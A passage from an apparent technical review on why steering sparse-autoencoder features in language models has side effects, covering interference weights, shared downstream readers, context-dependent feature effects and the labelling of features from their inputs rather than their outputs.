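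But many close neighbours probably have related meanings. For example, the eleven San Francisco features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary are likely to have similar directions. Steering one of them would also affect the other ten, but this would hardly count as an off-target effect. Off-target effects depend on how much a feature overlaps with the directions used to read *other* concepts, and the crowding figures do not distinguish this from overlap between related features.

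Some overlap between feature directions may also be useful to the model. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference behaves like noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated, and the model then does best to keep their directions as far apart as possible. When features often occur together, overlap can strengthen the correct signal, because each feature is evidence for the other. The spillover from abortion to immigration in Claude 3 Sonnet might therefore come from an overlap that reflects a learned association rather than from a shortage of dimensions.

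An SAE can add overlap that is not in the model. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), decoder directions overlapped least when the SAE's number of active features per input roughly matched the true number. An SAE with the wrong sparsity setting learned directions that were more alike than the real ones. A measured overlap of 0.39 in a public SAE may therefore overstate how much the model's own concept directions overlap.

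### Virtual weights and interference weights

Part of a feature's off-target effect on a later feature or output token is fixed, and one can calculate it without running the model. This part depends on the virtual weight between the two, which is their total linear connection through the residual stream. For two features, the virtual weight in the simplest case is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder vector. For a feature and an output token, it is the dot product of the feature's decoder direction with the token's row in the unembedding. The logit weights that Bricken and colleagues used to study the Arabic feature's effects are virtual weights of this second kind.

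A layer with 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has 16.8 million virtual weights between them. If the residual stream has 256 dimensions, the decoder directions and the unembedding determine all of these weights with only about 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot adjust one virtual weight without changing others. If the model needs a strong connection between one feature and one token, training will also create interference weights, which are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions and exist only because many connections share a few dimensions.

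Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, showed this in a small network. It receives 100 features, each present in 2% of the examples, compresses them into 20 numbers with a matrix $W$, and tries to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b).$$

The virtual weights are the entries of $W^{\top}W$, one for each pair of an input feature and an output feature. Ideally, the 100 weights that connect a feature to itself would be large and the other 9,900 would be zero. The network cannot achieve this because all the connections pass through only 20 dimensions, so the 9,900 weights have various nonzero values.

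Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed, which changes its starting weights and the examples it sees. They plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The weights from a feature to itself were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were unrelated across the two networks, so a feature that pushed up an unrelated output in the first might push it down in the second. With longer training, the weights from a feature to itself agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more regular but still did not agree. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the logit weights of two language models.

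In this network, one could identify most interference weights by their small size. To test whether this holds generally, Olah and colleagues trained a network on a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights overlapped in size in that network, as they seem to do for the base64 feature in Bricken and colleagues' language model. The overlap disappeared when Olah and colleagues trained their network to convergence. They present the note as preliminary and ask readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

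In the toy experiment, the researchers know which connections the network is supposed to have. Nobody knows this in advance for a language model, so researchers need another way to identify interference weights. One option that Olah and colleagues discuss is to remove a single virtual weight and see whether the model's predictions get better or worse.

### Interference in a trained language model

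In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied this test to a one-layer transformer that they trained on English text and code. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no normalisation, so every linear path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using sparse features. They passed the transcoder's error through unchanged.

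They then calculated every virtual weight connecting the model's tokens, positions, features and output logits. This produced about 331 million virtual weights from 2.9 million parameters, and they scored each virtual weight in two ways.

A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities on ordinary text, whether for better or worse. Turner and colleagues estimated the difference between the output distributions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, the estimate is

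$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$ and the average runs over the training text. If the source is active at 1 and $w$ is 1, a token with a probability of 20% gives an effectiveness of 0.08, while a token with a probability of one in 100,000 gives 0.000005. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it points to a token that is never plausible when its source is active.

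A weight's *helpfulness* is the average change in the model's loss from removing the weight. The weight was helping if the loss rises and harmful if it falls. Helpfulness is the more direct test of whether a weight is interference, but it takes far more computation, so for most kinds of weight they estimated it only on samples.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model receives as a series of fragments. After "IN", it should predict "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model lower the logit for "utions". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both sensible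 continuations.

Both ends of this connection are tokens, not learned features, so the harmful weight cannot come from an SAE or transcoder separating the model's concepts badly. This makes it the clearest evidence that interference weights exist in a trained language model.

Features also have similar weights to output tokens. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Those weights are ineffective or harmful. Steering the feature would, through its direct path, raise the logits of Arabic tokens more than those of French ones. A label based on the texts that activate the feature would not indicate this effect.

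Other features have large weights that match their labels. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are on the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and the most negative are on tokens such as "European". So the size of the weights alone does not show whether a feature's direct effects match its label.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. The full model's loss was 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among all tokens.) Most of the virtual weights therefore contribute almost nothing on ordinary text.

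In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. But the helpful weights' total benefit was about 13 times the harmful weights' total damage, and in each family of weights, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

One would expect this, because training corrects an interference weight only when it noticeably hurts predictions. But training therefore limits the harm only on the kind of text the model was trained on. If a feature is active only on French text, its weight to Arabic tokens does little damage, because other parts of the model make those tokens implausible there. Steering can activate the feature in text where those other parts don't suppress Arabic tokens, and the same weight might then have a real effect. This is an inference from how effectiveness depends on $p_j$, since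 Turner and colleagues removed weights and did not steer features.

### Whether crowding predicts side effects

If overlap between directions causes the side effects, features in crowded parts of a dictionary should be harder to steer without affecting other features. Khan et al. and Duan both tested whether a dictionary's geometry predicts the effects of steering, but they measured different outcomes.

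Khan and colleagues chose features that were active more often on harmful requests than on neutral text, and kept those that changed the model's output when clamped. For each feature, they looked for the smallest steering coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts.

Features with more crowded neighbourhoods tended to need smaller coefficients. Excluding features that never reached the target, Spearman's rank correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, −0.51 at layer 22 and −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest correlation was −0.27. There was no clear relation at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B or among the steerable features of Qwen3-8B.

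Their explanation is that steering a crowded feature also pushes activations along its neighbours' directions, which in this case often promote refusal too. They report that the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. This fits the idea that leaks into nearby directions affect the model's behaviour. However, a feature whose neighbours point towards refusal probably points that way itself, so it might steer refusal well even if its neighbours had no effect.

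Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects, leaving them for future work, so their result doesn't settle whether crowded features have more of them. The geometry is compatible with either answer. At the same coefficient, a crowded feature leaks more into its neighbours. But it also needs a smaller coefficient for the same effect on refusal, which reduces the leakage into everything else.

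Duan measured spread directly in GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 300 features per model, he added the feature's decoder direction, with a coefficient of 1, to the last token's activation vector. He then used a second SAE in a later layer to count how many features in a fixed set changed by more than 0.05, and divided this count by the size of the change in the logits. He calls this ratio collateral per effect. He also measured stability, which is how consistently steering a feature changes the logits in the same direction across texts.

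The hypothesis came from the same reasoning as the overlap arithmetic. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the activation of a later feature $j$ when the activation vector is $h$, then for a small push

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d_f,$$

where $\Delta u_j$ is the change in feature $j$, $d_f$ the steered decoder direction and $\alpha$ the coefficient. The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ plays the part of the reader's direction $r$. A feature should disturb many others if its decoder direction overlaps with many such gradients. Duan could not compute these overlaps cheaply, so he used statistics available before steering. They described the feature's geometry, when it activates, which features activate with it, and how broadly it affects the logits directly.

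The table shows how well these statistics predicted the number of disturbed features, as a Spearman correlation on held-out features. "Geometry only" uses the lengths of a feature's vectors, the angle between them and crowding. "All but activation size" adds the other statistics except those for how strongly the feature activates. The last two columns come from a further test where Duan picked the features with the best and worst predicted behaviour and steered them on new texts.

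| Model | Mean crowding | Geometry only | All but activation size | Collateral per effect, predicted clean | Collateral per effect, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

In GPT-2-small, crowding was the best single predictor of the number of disturbed features, with a correlation of 0.47. Crowding did not predict this number in Pythia-70M, although that model's dictionary was almost as crowded. In both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was how broadly a feature directly affects the logits.

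Screening features in advance helped most in Llama-3.1-8B, where the predicted clean features had 26% less collateral per effect than the predicted messy ones. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2-small and 4% in Gemma-2-2B, and in Pythia-70M the difference could be due to chance. Duan chose the GPT-2-small features using geometry alone and used the larger set of predictors for the other models. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

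These results support a limited version of the superposition explanation. Geometry partly predicts spread in three of the four models, but the link between crowding and spread does not hold generally, and even the best set of predictors leaves most of the variation unexplained. Duan's measure also counts every change in a later feature as collateral, even when that feature represents the same concept. A San Francisco feature that activates several later features about San Francisco would therefore look messier than one that activates a single unrelated feature.

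Crowding may predict poorly partly because it ignores when features are active. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) observes that researchers nearly always measure interference from the dictionary alone, and proposes combining its geometry with activation statistics. Two directions can overlap considerably without harm if their features are never active together. Turner and colleagues mention that many virtual weights in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect are never active at the same time. But steering can activate combinations of features that don't occur in ordinary text, so co-occurrence in ordinary text may also be a poor guide.

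### Reducing the overlap directly

A correlation between crowding and spread could have a common cause, such as the subject of a feature. A stronger test is to reduce the overlap and see whether the side effects shrink. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, attempted this in Gemma-2-2B. They first derived a bound on how far the output after an intervention can differ from the output of an ideal model in which the features do not interfere. For a push of size $\delta$ along feature $j$, the part of the bound that depends on the push is proportional to

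$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (d_k \cdot d_j)^2.$$

The bound falls as the decoder directions approach right angles, but only so far, because this sum must average at least $n/D - 1$ for any $n$ unit vectors in $D$ dimensions. For the 65,536 features of their SAE in 2,304 dimensions, the minimum is about 27, and random directions give about 28. Making a real dictionary more orthogonal can therefore remove little more than the crowding above the random level. The sum also counts thousands of tiny leaks that readers with thresholds would not respond to, so it may exaggerate how much the remaining overlap matters.

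Miller and colleagues continued training an SAE for the model's middle layer on mathematics problems, with a penalty on overlap between decoder directions. They then fixed the decoder directions, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it. They compared three penalty strengths with no penalty. Decoder overlap fell as the penalty rose, and accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems stayed about the same.

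To test interventions, they found twelve features for first names and replaced one feature with another whenever it became active. For example, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then wrote about Aquaman instead of Mike, and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. They tested such swaps on 3,960 problems, checking whether the model still solved the problem and used the right name. They report that a stronger penalty made the interventions more isolated.

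This is the closest of these studies to a causal test in a model larger than one layer, but it does not show why features of ordinary models have side effects. Fine-tuning changed both the SAE and the model, and may have altered how the model uses the features as well as how much they overlap. The test also covered only names and arithmetic, so a swap that changed the tense or tone of the answer would have passed.

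The direct evidence that superposition creates harmful connections comes from toy networks and a one-layer transformer. None of these studies traced a side effect in a larger model to a particular interference weight. In a deep model, later layers might cancel or amplify a small amount of interference. The abortion feature's influence on immigration answers could come from an accidental overlap, a learned association, or both.

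The comparison of random seeds suggests a way to separate these causes. One could train the same language model on the same text with two different seeds, find matching features in both models, and steer them. Side effects caused by interference should mostly differ between the two models, as the interference weights did in the toy networks, while side effects caused by associations in the training text should appear in both. Small models such as Pythia-70M would take little compute to train twice.

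## Shared downstream readers and effects that change with context

Side effects that appear in every training run of a model may arise because many later parts of the model have learned to use the same feature. They are probably not accidents of crowding. For example, a feature for "this text is French" is useful to the parts of the model that predict French vocabulary, accented letters and French quotation marks. Steering it should change all three together, because each part learned during training to respond to it.

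Steering a feature affects a shared reader in the same way as an unrelated one, through the overlap between the reader's direction and the feature's decoder direction. But for a shared reader, training made this overlap large because using the feature improved predictions. Shared readers can therefore produce side effects as large as the intended effect, even when the intended effect is strong.

Some of the side effects that Mueller and colleagues measured may be of this kind. Scientific prose uses the passive voice more than most fiction does, so a language model that has learned this should raise the probability of passive sentences when its science feature is active. Mueller and colleagues controlled how often two concepts occurred together in the text they used to train their SAEs, but not in the much larger body of text on which Pythia and Gemma were trained.

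### Features with many documented uses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) documented several features with many downstream uses in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. They checked the graphs by changing features in the original model.

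One graph shows how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, and another computes its last digit. When the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, a "lookup" feature in the second group becomes active and activates features for sums ending in 5.

The same lookup feature was active in many texts that contain no explicit addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the minute an observation ended. The observation had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted 45. The feature was also active in a table of business costs that rose by a regular amount, and in academic citations. The journal *Polymer*, for example, published its first volume in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. Volume 36 therefore appeared in 1995, and this sum also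 adds a number ending in 9 to one ending in 6.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the lookup feature while the model was completing the *Polymer* citation. The feature's direct effect on the predicted year was weak, but its indirect effect through the features for sums and output digits was strong enough to change the prediction. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

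A test with separate probes for clock times, prices and publication years could count three effects for this feature, although all three come from one operation that is useful in each case.

The same features can have conflicting effects. Given the code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the model continues with 27. Its features for "4 + 5" push it towards the output "9", but they also feed the computation that multiplies 9 by 3. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, influence which effect is stronger. Removing the "4 + 5" features might therefore make the model less likely to write 9 in one prompt and less likely to write 27 in another.

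A feature can also influence the words that lead up to its target. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", often become active at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features then activate features for comparisons, which help produce a phrase like "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the earlier words of the line as well as the last one. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. A probe for sentence structure would register a change in these poems, but the model needed that change to reach the new word naturally.

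These examples show that such features exist, but they are little evidence of how common the features are, because the researchers picked cases in which their method worked. They estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe a transcoder-based substitute that only approximates the model.

### Why one direction can have many effects

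The lookup feature has the same decoder directions in every text, but its effect on the output depends on the text. This is true of SAE features in general. Ablating feature $j$ always moves the activation vector along the same line, by $-f_j(x)\,d_j$, but every later layer then transforms that change in a way that depends on the context. For a small change, the effect on the logits is approximately

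$$\Delta_j^{(c)} \approx -f_j\,J^{(c)} d_j,$$

where $J^{(c)}$ is a matrix of slopes that gives how much each logit responds to a small movement in each direction of the activation space in context $c$. If the matrix were the same in all contexts, each feature would have one fixed effect on the logits, up to its size. It differs between contexts for at least three reasons.

MLP layers are one reason a feature's effect can change with context. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and removing the feature lowers the input by 2. In a context where the input was 5, the output falls by 2. Where it was 1, the output falls by 1, and where it was −3, the output doesn't change.

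Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, adds another source of variation. A change at one token affects the next-token prediction at a later position only if some attention head carries information between the two. Lindsey and colleagues found that steering the "rabbit" and "green" features affected the last word of the line only when they steered at the line break. Ablating a feature can also change which tokens the heads attend to.

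Models such as Gemma rescale the activation vector before each block of computation and again before the unembedding. If the rest of the vector is twice as long in one context as in another, the same change to the vector is roughly half as large after rescaling in the first context.

This context dependence is compatible with the nearly additive effects that Mueller and colleagues found. Additivity requires only that the response be roughly linear within each context, and the response can differ between contexts.

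Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features found using an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The same intervention therefore raised the logits of different tokens in each language, and a separate group of features determined the language.

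In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) also found that models they trained on different mixtures of languages used very similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding emerging in later layers. A feature from the middle of such a model can therefore have a consistent meaning without a consistent effect on any particular token.

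### Measuring how a feature's effects vary

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, systematically studies how a feature's causal effect changes with context. It introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which ablates the same feature in many contexts and describes the shape formed by the resulting logit changes.

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and public SAEs trained on its residual stream after layer 12. The SAEs were of three types (ReLU, Top-K and Matryoshka Batch Top-K), each with about 65,000 features. Matryoshka training requires small nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages some features to be general and others specific.

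For each context, Hoang and colleagues ran the later layers twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation vector and once from the same reconstruction without feature $j$. The difference in logits is the feature's removal effect. Comparing the second run with a run from the original activation vector would have mixed the effect of removing the feature with that of the SAE's reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues instead added this error back. Both methods isolate the same step along $d_j$, but in FEGA the later layers start from an imperfect copy of the activations and might respond somewhat differently than they would in the intact model.

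Each removal effect is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary. FEGA divides it by its length, which keeps its direction, $v_i$ in context $i$, and discards its size. It then measures how similar the directions are across $n$ contexts:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

The score is the average cosine similarity between the logit shifts that removing the feature causes in pairs of contexts. It is 1 if the shifts always have the same direction, and close to 0 if their directions are unrelated. A score of 0.80, the minimum for calling a feature's effect a single direction, corresponds to a typical angle of about 37 degrees between shifts.

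A low score can have several causes, so FEGA tests for a series of shapes in a fixed order and keeps the first that fits.

| Shape | What removing the feature does | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | Shifts the logits in one direction | Average similarity of at least 0.80 |
| Axis | Shifts the logits along one line, but in opposite directions in different contexts | One dimension holds at least 80% of the variation, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
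| Directional mixture | Has two to four distinct effects, each in its own group of contexts | Average similarity of at least 0.70 within each group |
| Low-dimensional span | Shifts the logits within a small set of dimensions | 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions hold at least 90% of the variation |
| Low-dimensional residual | Has an average effect plus variation of a few kinds | 2 to 4 dimensions hold at least 80% of the variation around the average |

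If no shape fits, FEGA checks for partial matches. It labels a feature unresolved if its effects are clearly spread over many dimensions, and undefined if they meet none of the criteria. It uses at most 64 contexts per feature and doesn't classify features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on the feature's role, which they described with two terms from programming. A value is a piece of data, and a pointer gives the location of one. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris concerns the same city whether the text is about capitals, European cities or tourism. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying an earlier word in the prompt, whose input depends on the context.

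To find pointer-like features, they used four tasks in which the prompt supplies the rule:

- Copying: the prompt contains a sequence of random words followed by a target word. When the sequence appears again, the model must output the target word.
- Word content: the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model must label a new list that contains one of the sets.
- Fictional rules: the prompt states rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model must complete them for a new name.
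- Translation: the prompt gives a few translated words, and the model must translate another.

Translation is a mixed case, because the model gets the format from the prompt but has to know the vocabulary. Each task had 50,000 examples, all of which the intact model answered correctly. Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active at the last token of at least 90% of the examples and met a similar requirement within groups of prompts that shared a template. They selected between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. The total of 239 counts some features more than once, because they were selected for more than one task.

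The value-like features came from a test in which the model recalls a city's country. An automatic procedure searched each SAE for a set of features that could change the model's answer about the country without changing its other answers about the city.

The table gives the shapes of the effects. The low-dimensional column combines the last two shapes in the table above with a few partial matches.

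| Features | Classified | One direction | Low-dimensional | Unresolved | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features, about 0.2%, had one consistent direction. Another 26 were axes or mixtures. About 19% had low-dimensional effects, meaning that removing them shifted the logits in a few recurring ways. For example, Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

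Of the 239 pointer-like features, 233 had unresolved or undefined effects. This is expected of a copying feature, because it has to raise different logits to help the model copy "apple" than to help it copy "car".

Pointer-like and value-like features differ in the low-dimensional column. Single directions were at least as common among pointer-like features (3 of 239) as among value-like ones, but three cases are too few for a comparison.

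### Whether the pointer-like features matter

A feature's effects might be scattered because the feature is unimportant and ablating it produces mostly noise. To test this, Hoang and colleagues ablated each selected set of pointer-like features together at the last token of the prompt, this time adding the reconstruction error back. They also ablated 20 random sets of the same size, matched to the selected features for how often and how strongly they were active. The table shows the model's accuracy after ablation, with the average for the random sets in brackets. Accuracy before ablation was 100% by construction.

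| Task | ReLU | Top-K | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word content | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Fictional rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

In all twelve cases, ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating the random sets. For the Top-K SAE, removing just nine features lowered accuracy on the word-content task to 18.4%. The selected sets are therefore important to the tasks, even though almost none of their features shifts the logits in a consistent direction. Unlike FEGA, which ablates features one at a time, these ablations removed each set's features together, so they don't show that each feature matters individually.

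### What the shapes can and cannot establish

Single directions are scarce partly because of how the study selected features. To qualify as pointer-like, a feature had to be active for nearly every example of a task, whatever the correct answer was. If such a feature helps produce the answer, its effect on the logits has to vary with the answer.

The value-like group has a different problem. The procedure selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, and so many features are unlikely to represent a city's country. Many probably have tiny effects. Because FEGA discards effect size, a tiny, erratic effect counts as much as a large one. Hoang and colleagues report running the model in low-precision arithmetic for one of their numerical checks. If they also did so in the main experiment, rounding could have scattered the smallest effects.

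About 56% of the value-like features and 67% of the pointer-like ones are also undefined, meaning they have no informative classification. The thresholds are conventions that Hoang and colleagues chose. With a minimum similarity of 0.6 instead of 0.8, more features would probably be classified as single directions. The experiments used one small model, one layer and one dictionary size, with mostly artificial prompts. They measured effects only at the logits, so a feature might have a simple effect on the next layer that later layers spread out.

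Even if the counts are accurate, a feature's effect can vary without involving several concepts. A copying feature changes different tokens in different prompts, but "copy the word that came next last time" is arguably a single function. Hoang and colleagues similarly note that directional mixtures might reflect different prompt templates or token positions rather than different meanings. Conversely, a consistent effect can involve several concepts. If removing a feature always lowered the logits of both Chinese words and cooking terms by the same amounts, FEGA would classify the effect as a single direction.

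FEGA's results are therefore most relevant to steering. They suggest that a feature's effect in a few prompts is often a poor guide to its effect in others. They do not show which parts of this varying effect the model uses.

### Telling shared readers from interference

A shared reader and an interference weight can have the same effect in a steering experiment. Both respond to the steered feature through a fixed overlap between directions, and both produce side effects that add up when a researcher steers several features. They differ in whether the connection serves a purpose in the model, and at least three kinds of evidence can help determine that.

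**Whether the connection lowers the loss on real text.** This is the helpfulness measure that Turner and colleagues applied to their one-layer transformer. For a connection from a feature to an output token, they derive a simple formula for how much the loss changes when one removes the connection:

$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if the token comes next}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

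Here $p$ is the probability that the intact model gives the token, $s$ is the feature's activation and $w$ is the virtual weight. Suppose a French feature has activation 1, its weight to the word "est" is 1, and the model gives "est" a probability of 20%. Removing the connection raises the loss by about 0.86 when "est" comes next and lowers it by about 0.14 when it doesn't. The connection therefore lowers the average loss if "est" comes next more than about 14% of the time when the feature is active. A positive weight from the same feature to an Arabic token that never follows French text can only raise the loss.

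A related result supports using loss for this purpose. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns to rank the parts of a model by importance. In a toy network from Olah and colleagues, keeping the highest-ranked virtual weights and setting the rest to zero filtered out the interference weights and brought the loss below that of the original network.

The measure takes a lot of compute to estimate. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the average effect of each weight in a random sample. The formula also applies only to connections that lead directly to output tokens. For other connections, they don't expect the measure to scale well to the largest models. A connection that matters only in rare text could also look useless if the measurement includes too little of that text.

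The comparison of toy networks suggested testing whether the side effect recurs across training seeds, which requires retraining the language model itself. Retraining only the SAE leaves the model's weights, including the unembedding, unchanged. If the side effect then disappears, the cause was probably the way the first SAE divided up the activations.

Recurrence across models is also imperfect evidence that a connection is useful. Models trained on the same text may arrange related concepts in similar ways, and some unhelpful overlaps might recur as a result.

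If a model uses a connection, its effect should appear at the feature's natural strength, so removing the feature from text where it is normally active should affect the downstream reader. The lookup feature's role in the *Polymer* citation can be seen this way, because the feature was active there without any intervention and was part of the path to the correct year. An interference weight may have no noticeable effect without steering.

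Natural strength alone is not enough evidence, however. In the one-layer transformer, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was active whenever "IN" appeared, but its effect was weak and always harmful. The opposite error is also possible. If the model has several features that do the same job, ablating one of them might have little effect on a reader that does use it.

The three tests are more informative together than separately. If steering a science feature makes text more passive because the model has learned how scientists write, the connection should lower the loss on scientific text and recur in a model retrained with a different seed. Ablating the feature in a real scientific article should also make the model less likely to use the passive. A side effect on an unrelated output, such as a French feature making Arabic tokens more likely, should not lower the loss, should usually not recur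 with a different seed, and should be small when the feature is active at its natural strength.

The evidence so far is piecemeal. The French feature's weights to Arabic tokens fail the loss test in the one-layer model, but Turner and colleagues did not compare seeds or steer the feature. The lookup feature passes the natural-strength test in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing it spoiled a correct prediction for one citation, which is weak evidence that the feature lowers the loss. Nobody appears to have run the seed test on the side effects of steering in any language model.

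## Labels that describe a feature's inputs, not its effects

Interference and shared readers explain why a feature changes something besides its labelled concept. Both explanations assume the label is correct, but it may be wrong. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, so the label describes what the encoder responds to, whereas steering uses the decoder direction.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is most active on sentences about competition in finance and business, but that makes the model write about war when amplified. Someone who had labelled the feature "business competition" would count the writing about war as an off-target effect. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" link the two topics, which suggests that the feature promotes talk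 of war in business and social settings.

### How a language model writes a label

People cannot label millions of features by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and listed how strongly it fired on each. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, read the excerpts and wrote a short description of the pattern. The researchers estimate that labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

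*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a slightly different version, in which the labelling model receives a prompt with ten documents that activate the feature and ten that do not. The model must look at the marked tokens and the words before them, and infer when the feature is active.

Paulo and colleagues checked labels by giving them to a language model along with new texts. In one test, the model had to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, it had to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. Labels written only from a feature's strongest activations were concise and seldom matched irrelevant text, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range of activations covered more of them but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

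This procedure and its tests cover only when the feature is active, so two features that fired on the same texts but had different decoder directions would get the same label and score. An excerpt may include the words that follow the marked token, which gives the labelling model a hint about the feature's effect, but only in texts where the feature is active anyway.

### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

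Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words about reputation. No simple description fits its inputs, because the feature is active wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next, and many kinds of sentence lead up to such a word. A labelling model would have to work out how Gemma predicts that word to describe those sentences, but it could describe the effect just by noticing that text generated by steering with the feature keeps mentioning reputation.

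They call this an output feature, meaning one that causes a change in the model's output that is easy to explain in words. To find such features, they introduced intervention scoring, which measures how well a label $z$ fits the text a model writes while researchers steer the feature:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\log p(z \mid i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a continuation generated with steering, $g$ is one generated without it, and $p$ is the probability that a separate scoring model assigns to the label given the text. If $S$ is 1, the label is about 2.7 times as probable, on a geometric average, given the steered text as given the unsteered text.

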